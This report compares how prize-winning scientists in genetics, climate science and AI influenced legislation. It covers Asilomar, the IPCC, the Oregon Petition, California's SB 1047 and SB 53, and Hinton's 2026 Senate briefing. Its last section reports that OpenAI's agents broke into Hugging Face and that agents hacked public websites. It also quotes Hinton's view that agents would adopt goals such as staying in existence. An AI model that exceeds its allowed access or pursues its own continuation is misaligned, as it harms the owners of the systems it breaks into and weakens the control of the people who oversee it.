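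The ethics programme had no power over the project that funded it and could not slow the sequencing, refuse an experiment or decide who could patent a gene. In the early 1990s, NIH applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments. Watson, the Nobel laureate who ran the project, had created the programme with a few words at a press conference, but he could not persuade NIH, his employer, to change its position on patents. He fiercely opposed the applications, fell out with the agency's director and resigned in 1992. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent naturally occurring human genes.

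### Gene editing and the limits of a consensus

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made it much easier to alter human embryos, and any change to an embryo can pass to later generations. Jennifer Doudna, who had described the method in 2012 with Emmanuelle Charpentier, gathered a small group in California in January 2015 that included Berg and Baltimore. In March they published a statement in *Science* that strongly discouraged attempts to produce children with edited genes while the risks and ethics were under discussion. That December, Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington, which concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

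None of these statements was binding. In the same month, Congress used a spending bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving deliberately edited embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. The binding American rule therefore came from politicians, many of whom objected to embryo research on moral grounds, and it was stricter than anything the summit had asked for.

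In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had heard the arguments against this at a meeting on gene editing that Doudna helped to organise in Berkeley the year before. Several American scientists knew of his plans, including Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies. Emails that the Associated Press obtained show that He told Mello about the pregnancy in April 2018, and that Mello objected but remained an adviser. Nobody who knew made it public. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

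Self-regulation worked in 1974, when relatively few laboratories could splice genes and most depended on grants and on one another. CRISPR, by contrast, was cheap and widely available. He Jiankui also had his own money, and he wanted the fame of being first, which eminent colleagues could not take away by disapproving.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Charpentier and Berg, called in *Nature* for governments to commit to a moratorium of perhaps five years. Doudna did not sign, and that November she argued in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the world needed regulation. Charpentier and Doudna, who shared the 2020 chemistry Nobel for CRISPR, had backed different remedies, so people who wanted to follow the inventors' advice had to choose between the two.

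Before her 2020 Nobel Prize, Doudna had the access that laureates describe. She had testified to a House committee in June 2015, and Walter Isaacson was already writing her biography. She was also a founder of several gene-editing companies, so she had a commercial interest as well as expert knowledge. After the prize she kept speaking about embryo editing and about making gene therapies affordable, but it is hard to identify a rule that changed as a result. The American ban stayed in place, and an international summit in London in 2023 still judged creating gene-edited children unacceptable for the time being.

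### Asilomar, fifty years later

More than 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025. The 1975 organisers had avoided or barely touched two of the meeting's five themes, biological weapons and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. The historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, opened by describing three rival memories of the original meeting: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, and an elite's attempt to escape regulation, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Berg, who died in 2023, had sometimes doubted the enterprise. Asked on television in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

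Critics again objected to the guest list. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, published a statement in which critical groups complained that an applicant had been refused a place. Participants later endorsed 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. The entreaties went to a university library, whereas in 1975 a federal agency that could withhold grants had a committee ready to adopt the scientists' statement the next morning.

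## Climate science: individual eminence against the collective assessment

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who could reduce a danger by limiting their own experiments, climate scientists have to persuade governments to act, because the danger they study comes from fuel that other people burn. Since 1988 they have done this partly through well-known individuals and partly through a panel of hundreds of authors, few of whom the public could name.

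### What Hansen told the Senate

On 23 June 1988, during a drought and heat wave, James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect, the trapping of heat by gases such as carbon dioxide, was already changing the climate. Hansen had no Nobel Prize. His standing came from his research and his post as director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) put the warming at about 0.4°C above the 1950 to 1980 average. He gave natural variation about a 1% chance of producing that much warming, so he was 99% confident that the trend was real. That figure did not cover the cause, but he argued that the warming matched computer model projections for greenhouse gases. He called this a very strong case, while admitting that some of the detailed signs were only starting to emerge. He also said that nobody could blame a particular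 drought on the greenhouse effect.

Reporters blurred these distinctions. The Associated Press reported Hansen's caution about the drought but put the chance that he was wrong about the cause at 1%. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him as 99% certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

Within weeks of Hansen's testimony, according to Columbia Magazine, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. None of the bills produced a legal limit on emissions, and Congress still had not set one by June 2008, when the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming hosted him for an anniversary briefing (*Global Warming Twenty Years Later*, 2008). Hansen clearly gained attention and access, though the heat wave probably helped as much as his reputation did. Being a government employee also made him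 vulnerable. In 1989 the White House budget office rewrote part of his testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told the senators so.

### A panel that belongs to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also dates from 1988, but Skodvin's *Origin and Design* traces it to a resolution that the World Meteorological Organization's executive council passed in May 1987, before Hansen's testimony. Three international bodies had already appointed a group of six experts on greenhouse gases. One observer compared the six to private consultants, and the United States did not trust them to give a balanced assessment. The US Department of Energy had also rejected the report of a 1985 scientific conference because government officials had not prepared it.

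American agencies disagreed about how serious the threat was, and they compromised by proposing a body whose members would be governments. Skodvin thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any decision to cut emissions. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chairman, wanted broad membership because, he told a colleague, many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The six experts therefore lacked broad participation rather than competence, and a Nobel Prize for one of them would not have solved that problem.

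Governments nominate the panel's authors, and Skodvin notes that scientific merit is not necessarily the main criterion. The authors then take each report through four stages, which the IPCC (2024) describes in a fact sheet on its reviews:

1. They write a first draft from published research, and outside experts comment on it.
2. They revise the draft and add a summary for policymakers, and both experts and governments comment.
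3. They revise both again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Governments meet to approve the summary line by line and to accept the full report.

Reviewers made 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, completed in 2023. About 7% came in the final government round. Authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel publishes the answers. Sceptics can take part, because people could register as reviewers for an earlier report by declaring their own expertise.

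The IPCC (2024) explains in a second fact sheet that authors attend the approval meeting to check that each change to the summary agrees with the chapters. Governments can still keep statements out of the summary. In 2023 Finland wanted it to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Approving a sentence also makes it harder for a government to dispute it later. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the first climate treaty, told a researcher that taking part in the panel had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate.

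The panel was also much slower than Hansen to say that people were changing the climate:

| Report | Conclusion about human influence on warming |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for at least a decade |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence |
| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming (a chance above 66%) |
| 2007 | Very likely the main cause (above 90%) |
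| 2013 | Extremely likely the main cause (above 95%) |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that people have warmed the planet |

Hansen turned out to be right, but a senator in 1988 could not tell whether he was ahead of his colleagues or had gone beyond the evidence, as many of them thought. The panel reached its conclusions later, but people could accept them without trusting any one scientist. That advantage has made the panel a model for the International AI Safety Report.

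The panel supplies evidence and has others check it, but it has no power to set or enforce limits on emissions.

### Physicists with standing earned elsewhere

The best-known early opponents of these findings were three physicists who led the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 1984 to defend President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. None had a Nobel Prize, but each had led a scientific institution. Frederick Seitz, a solid-state physicist, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had founded the institute that Hansen later directed. William Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project and run a leading centre for ocean research. He knew climate science best, having chaired an Academy study of carbon dioxide in 1983.

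In 1989 they published a report that attributed much of the past warming to the Sun, and Nierenberg presented it to White House staff. Seitz attacked the panel itself in 1996, after its authors edited a chapter following a meeting with governments. Seitz, who had taken no part in writing the panel's report, mentioned his presidency of the Academy in *The Wall Street Journal* and wrote that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, replied that the edits answered comments from reviewers and governments. Seitz had nevertheless found a weakness in the panel's rules, which still let authors change a chapter after governments accept it if the change is needed to make it consistent with the summary. A suspicious reader can take that as adjusting the science to suit the politics.

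In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that the physicists acted for political reasons, having spent the Cold War opposing communism and come to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Seitz had also advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on its research programme. Oreskes and Conway argued that he and his allies used the tobacco industry's method of keeping a scientific question looking open for as long as possible, and that journalists helped by giving both sides equal space.

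The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among American climate scientists, put more weight on status. In the abstract that Pielke (2008) posted in *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*, she suggested that the three were defending their idea of science and of themselves as "a physicist elite". In a later article, which Curry (2013) quotes in *Anatomy of dissent*, Lahsen points out that they formed their values when nuclear physicists were at the top of the scientific hierarchy. By the 1980s, environmental science and computer modelling were gaining influence.

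The two explanations are compatible, but each explains some facts better than the other. Oreskes and Conway can explain why Seitz worked for a tobacco company, which had nothing to do with climate modellers. Lahsen can explain why physicists who had trusted elaborate calculations about missile defence were so hostile to climate models. Whether the physicists' scientific claims were wrong depends on the evidence about the climate, not on either explanation.

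Their defenders reject the focus on motives. In 2010, Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors argued that the 1983 Academy study reflected its committee's beliefs, not Nierenberg's politics, and that Oreskes and her colleagues had misread it. Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes the consensus on climate, offers a more general defence in *New Biography of Physicist William Happer Defends Intellectual Independence* (2026), which praises Happer, a Princeton physicist, for dissenting when others treat disagreement as heresy. Climate scientists at Princeton were divided on how to respond to him. Parry (2021) reports that eight of them signed a public letter about errors made by Happer's circle, though most people on campus thought it best to ignore him.

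The defenders are right that an outsider can contribute. *Merchants of Certainty*, an Asterisk essay critical of climate advocacy, notes that Hansen trained as a physicist and began by studying the atmosphere of Venus. But he then spent years publishing research on the Earth's climate that specialists could check for mistakes.

### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 Seitz wrote a letter asking American scientists to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. He signed the letter as a past president of the Academy. It came with an article by Robinson, Baliunas and colleagues (1998), *Environmental Effects of Increased Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, which gave the addresses of the Marshall Institute and a small institute in Oregon. The article's format was almost identical to that of the Academy's journal.

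The Academy's governing council responded on 20 April with the *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998), which said that the petition "has nothing to do with the National Academy of Sciences" and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article. The statement also cited an Academy study that had found the threat serious enough to justify a prompt response. The council included Sherwood Rowland, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing how industrial chemicals destroy the ozone layer. Edward David, a former head of Exxon's research company, abstained.

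Seitz was using the prestige of an institution he no longer led. The institution could publicly refuse to lend him its name, but it could not stop the petition. *Oregon Petition*, from DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate denial, puts the claimed total at about 17,000 signatures. *Scientific American* later took a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signatories who said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and could identify 26 of the 30. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of these was an active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five did not reply and one had died.

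The petition did not defeat the treaty. In July 1997, months before Seitz's letter, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton never asked it to ratify Kyoto. Senators would have worried about the cost and about competition with China even without Seitz.

Eminent doubters could still help to delay regulation, because opponents of a law need only make waiting look reasonable, while its supporters must convince a majority that a danger is real enough to justify the cost. A former president of the Academy who calls the science unsettled gives a reluctant politician a respectable reason to wait. *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics* (Lahsen, 2005) found that political interests had instigated many of the media campaigns that shaped Americans' understanding of climate change.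 It is impossible to separate any delay the physicists themselves caused from the effects of money, party politics and the price of energy.

### A laureate's theory of clouds

The Marshall Institute closed in 2015. In May 2023 its successor, the CO2 Coalition, announced that John Clauser had joined its board and quoted him as saying there was "no real climate crisis" (CO2 Coalition, 2023). Clauser had shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on quantum entanglement.

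Clauser argues that clouds act as a thermostat. When the Earth warms, more seawater evaporates and forms bright clouds, which reflect sunlight and cool the surface again. He considers this effect so strong that carbon dioxide hardly matters. Gavin Schmidt, who by then directed Hansen's old institute, checked the argument in RealClimate's *Clauser-ology* (2023). Clauser had started with 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, assumed that clouds cover 67% of the Earth and reflect 90% of the light that reaches them, and multiplied:

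240 × 0.67 × 0.90 ≈ 145 watts per square metre

Measurements show that clouds, ice, land and air together reflect about 100 watts per square metre, so clouds alone cannot reflect 145. Most clouds are too thin to reflect 90% of the light. The theory also predicts that clouds should reflect more sunlight as the world warms, but cloud cover and reflected sunlight both fell over about twenty years in which the Earth warmed by 0.5°C.

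Clauser had never published a paper on climate. Schmidt had published many, but he also made a mistake. He objected that Clauser had forgotten the night side of the Earth, then crossed the objection out after a reader showed that the figures already accounted for it. Someone with no training in physics can follow the comparison between 145 and 100, and it is much better evidence than either man's credentials.

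The prize did give Clauser access to President Joe Biden. He told Biden in person that he disagreed with his climate policies, but Biden kept them. In *Nobel Prize Winner Canceled by the IMF After Questioning Climate Change Data*, the legal commentator Turley (2023) repeats the CO2 Coalition's account of how the International Monetary Fund called off a talk by Clauser, and treats the cancellation as censorship. Refusing Clauser a platform therefore also brought his views some publicity.

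Laureates on the other side had also won for unrelated work. *Which Nobel Prize-winning physicist is correct on climate?* (2026), from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, compares Clauser with Steven Chu, who won the 1997 physics prize for trapping atoms with lasers. The reason to believe Chu is that he agrees with climate scientists. He also had far more power than Clauser, as Barack Obama's energy secretary from 2009 to 2013. During that time the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

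### What the climate prizes changed

The panel shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, for spreading knowledge about climate change. The Peace Prize is weak evidence of scientific quality because a Norwegian committee chosen by politicians awards it. Marc Morano, a critic of climate science, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the panel, unlike Clauser, had won for "political activism".

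Public belief did not rise after the award. In Pew Research Center's polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the Earth was warming was 77% in January 2007, 71% in April 2008 and 57% in October 2009. A financial crisis and a presidential election came between the second and third polls, so the fall doesn't show that the prize did harm. The panel might have lost some trust among Republicans by sharing the prize with Gore, but nobody appears to have tested this.

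Half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann for modelling the climate and identifying human influence on it. The Daily Climate calls it the first physics Nobel for a climate scientist. The award was a better test of scientific prestige than the Peace Prize because physicists had judged the work. It also came less than four weeks before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. No published study appears to have compared trust in climate scientists, or support for climate policy, just before and after the announcement. The 68-country survey of trust in scientists began a year later and had no earlier round to compare with.

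The experiments on agreement among climate scientists don't fill this gap, because a prize to two people does not measure agreement. The award also failed to persuade at least one eminent physicist, Clauser, who criticised it.

The ozone layer is a useful comparison because governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that destroy it, eight years before Rowland and two other chemists won their Nobel Prize. A few companies made most of these chemicals and expected to have substitutes, so strict limits cost far less than limits on fossil fuels would.

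### Strong evidence and weak law

The panel's first report helped governments negotiate a climate convention in 1992, which set no binding limits. The Kyoto limits followed in 1997, and *International Cooperation*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, calls them a "modest first attempt". Britain's Parliament went further in 2008 and made an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 legally binding, while American legislators, who had the same reports, passed no such law.

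In the United States, the panel's work affected regulation through an existing statute. In April 2007, six months before the Peace Prize, the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency formally found that these gases endanger public health and welfare, relying heavily on assessments by the panel and by American scientific bodies. Opponents sued, arguing among other things that the agency had handed its judgement to the panel. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2012 because the agency had weighed the evidence itself.

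The endangerment finding let the EPA limit greenhouse gas emissions but did not require the limits to be strict. Donald Trump's first administration left the finding in place and wrote weak rules under it, which was easier than disputing the science, according to *EPA kills foundation of greenhouse gas regulations*.

His second administration did dispute it. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding and cited a report by five scientists whom the energy secretary had chosen. The National Academies replied with a 135-page assessment, which concluded that the evidence of harm had strengthened since 2009. When the agency completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, it no longer relied on the five scientists, as Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects,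 and that the question was one of "statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis".

The collective assessment therefore won the scientific argument, but the agency still repealed the rule. This may still matter in court, because the agency must now depend mainly on how judges read the statute. States, cities and environmental groups have sued, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* by Menton (2026), who supports the repeal.

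A government can also leave the panel. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* confirms that the IPCC is one of them. The United States had pressed for an intergovernmental panel, partly to keep some control over it, but has now given up its seat at the meetings where governments approve the panel's summaries line by line.

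## Award-winning AI scientists in legislative fights, 2023 to 2026

Like climate scientists, AI researchers have sought political influence both as famous individuals and through collective reports. Their record is short, but prize-winners have argued for or against several bills, so readers can compare what they asked for with what became law.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading developer paused. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask for their reasons and got 37 responses. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and the computer scientist Moshe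 Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, but its findings are a good reason not to treat signatures as endorsements of a policy.

Geoffrey Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign. He announced his resignation on 1 May and began campaigning to convince governments, companies and citizens of the danger, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). Royle's *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (2023) reports that within days he said both had asked for his advice. By his own account, then, he had access to the American government 17 months before his Nobel Prize.

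O'Brien (2023) pointed out that the AI pioneers who were warning of dangers that spring disagreed about what those dangers were and how to prevent them. At the end of May, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. It proposed no law, which made it easier to agree on but also gave legislators nothing to put in a bill.

Bengio was more specific on 25 July, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. He asked for national and international rules and much more safety research. In September the two senators published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced AI models. This would have been strict governance, but Bengio can't take much of the credit because Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing to the same subcommittee in May, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who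 testified beside Bengio, also wanted a regulatory agency. Congress never turned the framework into law.

### Bengio's panels

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. About 30 governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but governments don't approve the summary line by line, as they do for the UN climate panel's reports. This makes the report quicker to produce and prevents one country from striking out a sentence, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the wording. The United States backed the first report but declined to back the second.

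Bengio also campaigns for strict rules, so a sceptic might suspect him of wanting alarming findings. The best protections against such bias are the report's many contributors and its practice of recording where they disagree. The report recommends no policies.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members, including Bengio, in February 2026. The United States voted against the list. This panel can't prescribe policy either. Both bodies supply evidence and leave policy decisions to governments.

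Bengio came closer to writing a rule in Europe, as one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They still write their own safety plans and run most of the tests, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and order a dangerous model off the market. Developers commented on every draft, so it is unclear from the published code how much of it was Bengio's.

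### Two letters in 2025

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or abilities of AI that no country would permit. Hinton and Bengio signed. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

A month later the two men signed a shorter statement from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. The institute evidently wanted breadth as well as scientific standing, which makes it harder to tell what the laureates' names added.

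### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best test of eminent AI scientists' influence, because they campaigned on both sides and a single official made the final decision. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

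Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's first deep-learning team, also opposed it because he thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the technology itself. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, whose collection of labelled photographs helped start the deep-learning boom, argued that the bill would hurt universities and people who publish their models openly. A developer might be held responsible for what others did with its model, and it cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded.

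The opponents had more obvious commercial interests than Hinton and Bengio, who did not work for a developer. LeCun worked for Meta, which releases open models and opposed the bill. Li had just founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned hard against the bill, and Ng invested in AI start-ups. But Li's point about downloaded copies was correct regardless of who funded her company, and Wiener amended the bill so that the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies under the developer's control.

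Politicians on both sides of the bill cited prominent scientists. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li's standing as California's leading AI academic when she came out against it, while Wiener's allies cited Hinton and Bengio. The most visible changes to the text followed a July letter from Anthropic, an AI company, asking for amendments. In August, Wiener dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

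Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Neither was Li's main objection, and the first is an argument for regulating more models. Companies, investors and members of Congress had also pressured Newsom, so his reasons for the veto may have had little to do with any scientist.

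The Academy announced Hinton's Nobel nine days after the veto, so SB 1047 can't show the effect of a Nobel. It shows only how much influence Turing laureates had with a governor when two of them supported a bill and the third opposed it.

### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom said that Li would help the state develop workable rules, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. By Jasanoff's account of advisers, Newsom had good reason to appear beside a famous scientist just after rejecting a popular safety bill. But these advisers were a poor choice if he wanted an excuse for doing nothing.

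The group's final report, in June 2025, warned that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Without endorsing a particular bill, it recommended that developers publish their safety practices, that outsiders verify them, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that companies tell the government about serious incidents.

Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing centre. In July he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and presented the changes as a response to the group's report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's opening findings credit the group with recommending "sound principles". No other American AI law has such a clearly documented link to an eminent scientist's advice. However, the findings name the group,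 not Li, and the lawyers and other researchers who worked on the report may have contributed more than she did.

| Question | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company writes a plan, but the law requires reasonable care and a state board can issue guidance | The company, in its own published plan |
| Who supplies the evidence? | The company and its auditor | The company, which must also report serious incidents; employees can report dangers |
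| Who checks it? | An outside auditor, every year | No outside check is compulsory, but the company must disclose any it uses |
| Can the authority say no? | The law forbids release at unreasonable risk, and the attorney general can go to court over harm or an imminent threat | No; the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan |

SB 53 is the more deferential law on three of the four questions. Li's group is not entirely to blame for that, because its advice inspired the law but was stricter in calling for outside verification. Wiener's July version required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

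### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act provides a second comparison, this time after Hinton had won the Nobel. He and Bengio supported the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring it close to SB 53. Another governor had blocked a similar clause before Hinton won the prize. His Nobel was not enough to save the clause in New York, though the conditions were not identical, since Trump had issued an order attacking state AI laws a few days before Hochul signed.

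Starting in January 2027, New York will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped this kind of outside check.

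No public record appears to connect the Illinois audit clause to a particular scientist. Li's group had recommended outside verification, but SB 1047 had required audits before that, and legislators are familiar with audits from company accounting. Hinton addressed state legislators in July 2026, after the Illinois legislature had settled the text.

### The senators' briefing

Well before Hinton briefed senators in September 2026, he had an ally in Congress in Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont. The two discussed AI at Georgetown University in November 2025, as Combs reported in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (2025). According to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, Hinton told the audience that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would adopt goals such as staying in existence.

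Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private, hour-long briefing on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Three years earlier, the heads of several of these companies had taken part in the Senate's first closed forum on AI.

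Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In a later interview, he said that one argument that had resonated with the senators compared regulating AI to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that medicines are safe. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, also reports that Hinton thought a voluntary slowdown by the companies was better than nothing but not enough, and that he wanted the government to have independent evaluators. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. At an earlier conference, which Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* summarises, he had compared AI regulation to environmental rules and asked governments to make companies invest heavily in safety.

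The remark about the FDA is weak evidence of influence, since it is the speaker's own impression of how his closed-door talk went. But the comparison has specific implications for a law. The FDA can block a new drug, because a company can't sell one without its approval. However, the agency relies mainly on trials that the company has paid for, so copying it exactly would leave AI developers supplying most of the evidence. Hinton's independent evaluators would provide evidence that doesn't come from the developers.

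Hinton's standing did not help a bill to shut down dangerous AI systems, and he had doubts about the idea. On 15 September, the day before the briefing, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass such a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, saying that Congress needed more facts and asking whether every search engine would need a shutdown switch. Hinton told CNN the same week that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Senators have also quoted his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, apparently without asking what remedy he prefers.

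A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill's central demand matches the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2025. Sanders and Casar had already announced the bill before the briefing, as Irwin (2026) reported on 4 September in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, so the briefing did not inspire it. As of early December, Congress has not passed the bill.

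Alabrese and colleagues found that scientists who look partisan lose credibility with the other side, so Hinton takes a risk by working so closely with Sanders. He has also called Trump's opposition to AI regulation "crazy" and blamed the technology lobby for it, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*. AI regulation has not yet divided people neatly by party, and Bannon and Sanders both appeared at an event on AI in Washington the day before the briefing.

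### Why lawmakers took an interest

Members of Congress had several reasons to worry about AI that September, most of them unrelated to prizes. In a letter asking for a vote on their bill for federal testing of AI systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Both senators had heard Bengio testify in 2023. His testimony may have prepared them to take the incidents seriously, but the incidents were the reason they gave their colleagues.

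The timing suggests that warnings from inside the companies mattered at least as much. Irwin found Congress quiet in early September, even though the break-in at Hugging Face had happened in July. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that this drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom spoke about AI. The summer recess doesn't explain the earlier silence, because the House was also away when its members responded to Coxon. Even Sanders, who had Hinton available, pointed to Coxon's post in his invitation to senators (Curi, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, 2026).

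Coxon had no famous prize, but he had recent knowledge of both companies, and his warning involved giving up his job. Two weeks after the Hugging Face briefing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, testified publicly to a subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. An insider without a prize could therefore get at least as much access as a laureate.

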